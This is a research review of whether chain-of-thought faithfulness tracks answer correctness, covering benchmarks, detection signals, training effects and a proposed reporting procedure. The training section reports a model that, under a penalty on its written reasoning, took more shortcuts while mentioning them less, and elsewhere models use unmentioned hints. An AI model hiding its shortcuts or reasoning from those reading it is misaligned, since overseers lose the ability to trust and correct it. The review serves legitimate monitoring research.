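To see whether faithfulness and accuracy are correlated, the researchers compared them across combinations of model and task. The raw figures showed a slight trend, but it disappeared once they controlled for model and task. The remaining correlation was 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.31.

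That is good evidence against a strong link, though a modest one would also fit the data. The figures are averages for a whole task, so we can't tell from them whether faithful traces are right more often than unfaithful ones within a task. The accuracy figures also measure whether answers are correct, not whether the steps are true.

The way the researchers chose outputs also limits the results. They left out every problem where the model's own reasoning already supported the same answer as the inserted text, because nothing could be learned from the model keeping that answer. Since the inserted text always argues for a wrong answer, this removes nearly all the true-or-false questions that the model first got wrong. For logic, tables and paper review, the results therefore provide little evidence about the mistakes that models make on their own.

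### Other evidence on whether the two go together

*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* measures faithfulness without inserting mistakes. (The two dimensions are faithfulness and efficiency, not correctness.) A language model first works out which earlier steps each step logically needs. The researchers then calculate how strongly the model's prediction of the step depends on those supporting steps, *D*₂, and how strongly it depends on the rest of the earlier text, *D*₁:

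unfaithfulness = *D*₁ / (*D*₁ + *D*₂)

In one check, a Qwen3 model privately received its own earlier answer, a note that an expert considered it correct, and an instruction not to mention this. The unfaithfulness of the answer step rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on one set of mathematics problems and from 2.9% to 6.2% on another.

The next table compares wrong and right answers from that model. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher unfaithfulness score than a randomly chosen right one, minus the chance of the reverse. Zero means that neither kind of answer is more likely to have the higher score.

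| Question set | Answer step | Whole trace |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | −0.12 | 0.19 |
| Omni-MATH-2 | −0.12 | 0.15 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.25 | −0.18 |

The signs differ between datasets and between the two columns. In every model and dataset, however, unfaithfulness at the answer step increased with the model's uncertainty about its answer, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.80.

This measure also partly depends on correctness. It assumes that each step follows from some set of earlier steps, but an invalid inference doesn't follow from any. The program that maps the steps must still select some earlier steps as its support, and the selection affects the score.

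Human labels give a different result. For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label more than 1,000 traces from four models as faithful or unfaithful. The questions covered logic, mathematics, biology and common misconceptions. The labeling rule separates faithfulness from correctness, so a trace with wrong steps is still faithful if it truthfully shows how the model reasoned. Even so, the experts labeled 52% of the traces with wrong answers unfaithful, compared with 23% of those with right answers.

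| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 605 | 185 |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 |

All four combinations are common, so neither property guarantees the other. They are clearly associated, however, and there are at least three possible reasons.

Unfaithful reasoning and wrong answers may occur together partly because of how the experts labeled the reasoning. They couldn't see inside the models, so they looked for signs of unfaithfulness in the text. They labeled 58% of the unfaithful cases "spurious reasoning chains", a category that includes gaps and contradictions, which bad reasoning tends to have whether or not the model used it. The experts may also have known which answers were wrong, which could have influenced their labels. Or hard questions may actually cause both problems, as when a model that lacks the necessary knowledge makes up a plausible explanation.

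The researchers found that a judge model detected unfaithfulness better when prompted to look for it directly than when prompted to look for errors, on 14 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. But the prompt about errors usually came second among the eleven methods they tried, ahead of most tests that edited the reasoning. This suggests that the labels still reflect correctness to a considerable degree.

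### Tests that depend on whether the text is true

Even if the two properties are distinct, a test for one may respond to the other. This is a particular problem for tests that insert mistakes, because they also measure how good a model is at noticing them. Suppose a model has answered 189 K, and the researchers insert reasoning that uses 7/5 and concludes 227 K. RFEval's formula gives these results:

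| What the model does next | Consistent? | Influenced? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 7/5 and answers 227 K | Yes | Yes | Faithful |
| Switches to 5/3 without comment and answers 189 K | No | No | Unfaithful |
| Explains that 7/5 is wrong for helium and answers 189 K | Yes | No | Unfaithful |

Knowledge of the subject can lower a model's faithfulness score. A model that doesn't know the ratio for helium is likely to accept the 7/5 and score as faithful. If the model knows the ratio, it scores as unfaithful even when it openly explains the mistake, because neither its stance nor its answer has changed. Such open corrections can't account for most of the 49.7%, since inconsistency was the main cause of failure.

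This may help explain why scores were lowest in mathematics and code, where models can check a step most easily. Han and colleagues give the related explanation that a model has to fix any local error in these tasks to reach a conclusion, and often does so without mentioning it. Difficulty matters for the same reason, and Jia and Mu's model followed altered steps more often on harder questions.

The repair test has a similar problem, because the experimenter must know the true value to insert it. Trying several values, such as 4/3 and 5/3, removes that requirement, but a model may still follow 5/3 and reject 4/3 because only 5/3 matches what it learned in training. Experimenters can therefore test reliance without judging whether the original step is correct, but the result still depends on what the model has learned.

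### Signals that fail on wrong answers

Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) raise a more serious practical objection in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*. Using the released FaithCoT-Bench labels, which differ somewhat from the published counts, they found that 233 of the 340 unfaithful traces (69%) had wrong answers. They then tested how well various signals separate unfaithful traces from faithful ones. The table gives AUROC scores for 633 traces from two open models. A score below 50% means that the signal tends to rate faithful traces as less faithful than unfaithful ones.

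| Signal | All traces | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer is wrong | 69.6% | – | – |
| How much removing a step changes the answer | 34.9% | 33.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini as a judge of faithfulness | 77.1% | 83.2% | 63.5% |

The answer's correctness predicted the labels at least as well as any signal calculated from the text or from edits. Only the judge model did better. Among wrong answers, no calculated signal was detectably better than chance, and the judge did much worse than it did among right answers.

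The step-removal score failed as a test of faithfulness because it measures how much the model's answer depends on the written steps, and those steps may still misdescribe where the answer came from. Researchers had assumed that reasoning is faithful if deleting steps changes the answer. But the answer may also change when the model wrote the steps to justify an answer it couldn't reach by itself. When a model has really solved a problem, it can often work out a deleted step again, so its answer stays the same.

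The human labels could be at fault, since people are poor at telling which sentences in a trace matter. Angdembay and colleagues therefore ran the same score on traces that needed no human labels, in which a model first answered a question wrongly, then switched to the right answer after a hint it never mentioned. The score again ranked more pairs of traces in the wrong order than in the right one, with AUROCs of 38.9% for a Llama model and 25.1% for a Qwen model. This result supports their explanation but isn't independent evidence that the score fails, because they took the genuine traces from problems the model could solve without help.

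The failure on wrong answers is uncertain. The confidence intervals allow for modest success, up to an AUROC of about 60% for step removal. All the labels also come from one benchmark, whose annotators, the researchers think, probably knew which answers were wrong. A probe on the model's activations reached 67% on wrong answers from Llama, though only 55% on those from Qwen.

Faithfulness and correctness are still different properties, but a faithfulness test with a good overall score may mostly be detecting wrong answers. Such a test may be useless for telling whether a false step led the model to its wrong answer or was part of a made-up justification. Anyone trying to correct the step that caused the error needs to know which it was. Researchers should therefore report a test's accuracy separately for right and wrong answers.

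### How training changes the text

Training can move accuracy and faithfulness in different directions. Han and colleagues compared versions of two 7-billion-parameter models after different stages of training. The table gives the share of faithful outputs.

| Training after the base model | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 65.9% |
| Worked examples | 60.1% | 61.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 58.7% | not tested |
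| Worked examples, then reinforcement learning | 46.3% | 50.9% |

Adding reinforcement learning after worked examples lowered faithfulness by 14 points in one family and 10 in the other. The researchers suggest this is because the rewards depend on the format and the final answer, not on whether the reasoning leads to that answer. When they used a public reward program to score outputs from four DeepSeek models, inconsistent outputs received an average reward of 0.67, slightly higher than the 0.63 for consistent ones.

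Reinforcement learning alone made almost no difference to MiMo, so it doesn't always have this effect. It may also have made the models better at noticing inserted mistakes, which would lower their scores even if they relied on their own reasoning as much as before.

In a milder example from *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, training a small Qwen3 model on its own correct solutions raised its accuracy on MATH from 75.7% to 78.2%, while its unfaithfulness score rose from 17.3% to 19.8%. When the training also rewarded dependence on the supporting steps and removed steps that didn't lead to the answer, the model reached 78.8% accuracy with an unfaithfulness score of 18.3%. On a harder set of problems, training without these additions left the unfaithfulness score unchanged.

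Penalizing what a model writes can have a larger effect. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, but features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

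In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is fairly strong evidence that the penalty on the text caused the decline in mentions. The run with the penalty was small and not part of any released model, and at its end the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts.

Penalizing false statements might have a similar effect, though this is an inference that the Google run did not test. Suppose a checker penalizes a model for writing that helium's ratio is 7/5. The model could learn the right ratio. It could also learn to write 5/3 while still calculating with 7/5, or to leave the ratio out and write only 300 × 2^(−2/5). In the last two cases, the checker would find fewer false statements about the ratio, but the answer would still be 227 K.

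There is reason to expect less concealment here than in Google's case. A successful shortcut earns a reward, so training encourages the model to keep using it and stop mentioning it. A false ratio usually leads to a wrong answer, which earns no reward, so training on answers also pushes the model toward the right ratio. And if a calculation is too long to do without writing it down, the model can't easily write one value and use another. The risk of concealment should be greatest where the false belief doesn't reduce the reward, for example when the model only has to say whether the gas gets colder, or when the answer key contains the same mistake.

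An experimenter could test whether the training corrected the computation or only the text by measuring faithfulness and correctness before and after it. If false statements become rarer and the answers improve on questions where the true and false ratios lead to different results, the training has probably corrected the computation. If the wrong answers remain and edits to the ratio have less effect than before, it has probably changed only the text.

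### Reporting the two measurements side by side

Averages for a whole set of traces aren't enough. If 20 of 100 steps are false and the answer depends on 30 of them, the number of false steps that the answer depends on could be anything from 0 to 20. Both measurements have to cover the same steps. A workable procedure is:

1. Split each trace into single claims, and fix the list before anyone judges or edits them.
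2. Have one person or program label each claim as true, false or undecided, and each inference as valid or invalid, without seeing the final answer or the results of any edits. Hiding the answer matters because checkers tend to pass reasoning that leads to an answer they believe is right.
3. Have someone else edit the claims, including true ones, without seeing those labels. For each claim, try at least two replacements, predict the answer that each implies, and measure how much more often the model gives it. Count open corrections separately.
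4. Record whether the final answer follows from the text.
5. Put the results together claim by claim, with separate totals for traces with right and wrong answers.

The record for the gas traces might look like this. Each effect is the increase in the probability of the predicted answer after an edit, and the values are invented.

| Claim in the trace | Final answer | True? | Effect of editing it | Answer follows from text? |
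|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ratio is 5/3 | 189 K, calculated | Yes | 0.75 | Yes |
| The ratio is 5/3 | 189 K, copied from a hint | Yes | 0.05 | Yes |
| The ratio is 7/5 | 227 K | No | 0.80 | Yes |
| The ratio is 7/5 | 189 K | No | 0.05 | No |
| The piston formula holds for a gas rushing into a vacuum | 189 K | No | 0.70 | Yes |

The ratio behind 227 K and the misapplied piston formula are both wrong and have large effects on the answers, so correcting them should change those answers. Correcting the 7/5 in the trace that answers 189 K would help only someone who reads the reasoning. The copied answer needs a different remedy because the physics in that trace is correct.
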